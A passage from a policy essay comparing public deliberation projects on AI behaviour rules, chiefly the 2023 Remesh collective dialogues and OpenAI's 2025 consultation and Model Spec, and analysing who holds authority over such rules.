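| What they judged | One another's answers, then the guidelines | AI replies to prompts that OpenAI chose |
| Exchange of views | Participants read and voted on other people's answers | Participants gave individual rankings and reasons |
| Who wrote the rules | GPT-4 and the facilitators, with advice from experts | Researchers and a language model |
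| Vote on the final text | About 1,000 people | None |
| Who decided on adoption | Nobody, since the results bound no one | OpenAI staff |

OpenAI's 2025 work resembled the 2023 project in one respect, which was its focus on preferences that participants shared. Tyna Eloundou, who co-wrote the January 2024 announcement, was also a core contributor to the 2025 work, so its designers had access to the lessons of the grant program. But OpenAI did not name the Remesh project as a source of its method, and the resemblance doesn't prove a connection.

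### Who decides on the rules in 2026

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes an internal process in which any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Dozens of people have written parts of the text. OpenAI attributed many changes to feedback forms, public criticism and "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs", but didn't identify which changes came from which source. The release notes for the October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 updates don't mention any consultation.

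OpenAI reorganized the document on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists its five central values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI invited the public to comment on the values and its proposed trade-offs. Open comments can bring in objections that staff missed, but they can't show how much support a rule has across the population because respondents choose themselves.

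In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi found the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He remarked that few people would disagree with the five values but that the values often conflict. OpenAI would therefore learn little from a public vote on them, just as the near-unanimous support for objectives in the 2024 mental health project left the disputes over particular rules unresolved.

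### Three clauses beside OpenAI's rules

In 2023, 81 percent of medical voters wanted the AI to always make clear that it isn't a qualified professional. OpenAI's usage policies effective 29 October 2025 forbid tailored advice that requires a license, such as medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. This rule is similar, but it governs what people may do with the assistant rather than what the assistant writes in every reply.

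Many users took the policy to mean that ChatGPT would stop giving medical advice. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* quotes a denial by Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, who said that model behavior had not changed and that ChatGPT "has never been a substitute for professional advice". The policy also has a likely origin unrelated to public opinion. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, interprets the revisions as an attempt to limit liability, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) gives a similar account.

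OpenAI has been moving away from having the assistant give warnings in every case. It said a March 2026 update reduced unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback. Its closest match to the clause is in the rules for users aged 13 to 17, added in December 2025. Under those rules, when there is a credible risk of harm, the model should make clear that AI can offer guidance and information but can't replace real-world care. The 2023 voters supported a reminder for all users, whatever the risk.

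OpenAI also seems to differ from the 2023 guidelines on treatment advice. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave incorrect medication doses as an example of a task that the assistant understands but carries out badly. The remedies it listed include avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own decisions. This implies that the assistant may answer questions about doses, provided it answers correctly. A parent with a feverish child would probably get more help under the Model Spec than under the 2023 ban on treatment advice.

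Under the clause on mental health crises, the AI should respond with kindness and provide current contact details for a helpline. In October 2025, OpenAI updated one of its models to recognize distress better, use supportive language and direct people to crisis resources. The content is almost the same, but OpenAI said that mental health experts had guided the update.

The clause calling for regular updates is the one most likely to have had an influence. OpenAI singled it out in January 2024, before the first Model Spec appeared, and in the October 2025 edition the company promises continuous updates based on feedback and experience. It revised the document at least six times between February 2025 and October 2026. The voters on wars and conflicts also wanted changes communicated openly and promptly, and OpenAI publishes a log of them. But software companies routinely revise their documents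 and publish the changes, and no source shows that OpenAI did so because of the vote, so the agreement is best treated as coincidence.

Rules also differ in who can override them, which a comparison of their wording leaves out. OpenAI gives every rule in the Model Spec a level of authority. Nobody outside the company can override rules at the top two levels, root and system. Developers who build products on the model can change the rules below those, and users can change many of them too. For example, a user can override the default of objectivity by explicitly asking for a particular point of view.

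The 2023 clauses have no such levels. A hospital that builds an assistant for its own doctors would want to remove the reminder that the AI isn't a doctor. A user practicing for a debate might want a one-sided account of a border dispute, but 84 percent of voters supported a clause against taking sides. In the final vote, people said whether they supported each rule, but not whether developers or users should be able to set it aside. OpenAI would have had to decide that for every clause it adopted.

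### The argument that the process confers authority

OpenAI's defense of having a written Model Spec also provides a reason to involve the public. The company argued that a more intelligent model can't work out the right behavior by itself, because people disagree about values and intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs to make. Similarly, OpenAI's employees know more than the public about how a model works, but that knowledge doesn't entitle them to decide how cautious an assistant should be with a worried parent.

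Konya and colleagues want rules that reflect what they call informed public will, and they see their process as a way to align powerful systems, from governments to advanced AI, with that will. Their claim to democratic authority depends on informed participants, support across groups, and a final public vote. Participants learn about the issue and consider other people's views, so their answers should be better than first reactions. Support in every segment means that a majority hasn't simply imposed its wishes on groups such as Republicans or Black participants. The vote lets people who had no part in the drafting judge the actual text, including any changes made by GPT-4, the experts and the facilitators.

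These features make the result better evidence of public opinion than an ordinary poll, but they don't give it authority. A referendum binds a government because the law makes its result decisive, while a government can ignore a poll with identical numbers. A vote against the guidelines in the 2023 final sessions would not have changed OpenAI's products, and no one can document any change that resulted from the vote in favor.

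The voters also had no mandate from the people the rules would affect. Konya and colleagues suggest that the process could represent all of humanity, but their run represented only the United States. ChatGPT has users around the world, and one in Kenya or India could reasonably ask why 1,000 Americans should decide what she may learn about a war in her region. Even within the United States, the voters came from a panel that people sign up for, so most citizens could not have been selected.

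### A company that may ignore the answer

Part of the objection to OpenAI's role is about who sets the questions. In 2023 the team picked two of its three topics itself, which made this less of a problem, but in 2025 OpenAI chose every prompt. The grant program covered only model behavior, so participants had no vote on how the company makes money from its assistant or who should own it.

The larger problem is that the company can reject the results. In 2025 OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to higher-ranking rules, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users can't override.

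OpenAI argued that a responsible company couldn't adopt every popular proposal, because participants judged individual replies and couldn't see what would happen if millions of people received similar ones. A permissive rule on political persuasion might look harmless in a single conversation but help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. OpenAI also said that participants didn't weigh principles against one another. For example, they didn't consider children's safety when they judged erotic writing.

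But the reviewers also considered product changes already under way and practical constraints on deployment. These are legitimate business concerns, and they give the company a stake in the outcome. The discussion took place inside OpenAI, so an outsider can't tell whether a proposal failed because it was dangerous or because it was inconvenient. A consultation like this can improve the rules and let the public see some of the disagreements, but it doesn't transfer any power to the public.

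### Half an hour of deliberation

A collective dialogue gives participants little time to learn and reconsider. Recruitment for the runs on wars and vaccines cost about $6 a person, and participants earned at least $12 an hour, so the average session can't have lasted much more than half an hour. The same calculation for medical advice gives an upper limit of about 40 minutes. First dialogues may have taken longer than final votes, but they also required participants to do much more.

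Half an hour is probably enough to decide whether an AI should admit that it can make mistakes. It seems too short to decide who should determine whether a medical consensus exists, because people need to think through the consequences of each answer. Konya and colleagues suggest a longer process in which participants can question experts, or chatbots that teach each participant at their own level. Both would raise the cost, and chatbots would give another language model influence over what participants think.

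Defenders can reply that a short session with 1,000 people reveals differences between groups that an assembly of 100 can't measure. An organizer could combine the two, using dialogues to find where people disagree and then having a smaller assembly spend weeks on the disputed points. OpenAI accepted that its 2025 consultation needed more context and more time for deliberation. The consultation was weaker in that respect than the 2023 project, whose participants at least read one another's answers.

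### Language models between the people and the text

Software predicted most of the votes in the 2023 dialogues, and GPT-4 wrote the first clauses. In 2024 the philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali examined such uses in *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?* They argued that some parts of a democratic process are valuable in themselves, so automating them loses something even if the result stays the same. They also argued that people with conflicting interests need fair and transparent procedures. They would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions but welcome them in the informal public sphere, where people find information, form groups and hold their leaders to account.

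By this standard, the 2023 process is easier to defend as advice than as a decision, and the objection grows stronger as the process gains authority. A company that has GPT-4 summarize what people said, and then takes responsibility for its own rules, is using the model as a research tool. But if the company claims that the public made the rules, GPT-4 did part of the work credited to the public.

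The best reply is the final vote, in which people judged every clause themselves. The vote shows that they accepted the text, but it can't show that they would have written it or that it was the best possible draft. Lazar and Manuali's concern about transparency also overlaps with the Carnegie Endowment's demand for a traceable outcome. OpenAI raised the same concern about its own method, warning that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough because people find those parts harder to interpret.

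### What a prior commitment would change

A company could answer much of the criticism by publishing what it will do with the result before the first session. It might promise to adopt every clause that passes a stated threshold. The table applies the team's 2024 threshold for overall support to the 2023 results.

| Guidelines | Clauses | Clauses above 75 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 11 | 4 |
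| Wars and conflicts | 15 | 15 |
| Vaccines | 12 | 9 |

OpenAI would have had to adopt 28 of the 38 clauses. The medical results would have changed the assistant's behavior in a way few people voted for. The reminder that the AI isn't a doctor would have passed, while the ban on treatment advice and the instructions for urgent treatment would have failed. OpenAI would have been free to let its assistant diagnose illnesses with a warning.

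All the war clauses would have passed, including the two that conflict over the student's question about guerrilla ambushes. OpenAI wants its rules to be clear enough that two readers can agree whether a reply to a realistic prompt breaks them, and these clauses don't meet that standard. A binding commitment would need a way to settle such conflicts, or the company could regain its discretion by choosing how to interpret the clauses.

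A weaker promise would be to either adopt each clause or publish the reason for refusing it, by a fixed date. This would allow refusals based on legal limits or on dangers that participants couldn't see. OpenAI partly did this in 2025, when it published proposals it had rejected and its reasons. But it had made no public promise to act on the results, and nobody outside the company had the power to challenge a refusal.

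In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposed using federal purchasing to put outside pressure on AI companies. The US government would select 100 citizens at random for two-year terms on a council and give them three months of training in AI. The council would choose three constitutions, which are documents like the Model Spec that set out a model's values. Federal agencies would buy AI only from companies that train their models on one of the three. A company could refuse, but it would lose the contracts, and Frazier expects private customers to prefer approved models too.

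The plan addresses the company's freedom to ignore the public, and its council would have far more time to learn than Remesh participants had. But it gives the public less say over the content, because the council selects constitutions without drafting them. AI companies and research organizations could submit candidates, while members of the public would need 100,000 signatures to add one. A collective dialogue could help write a public candidate, which the council would judge instead of the company. Collecting the signatures would probably be harder than running the dialogue, so the council might choose mainly among texts written by AI companies.
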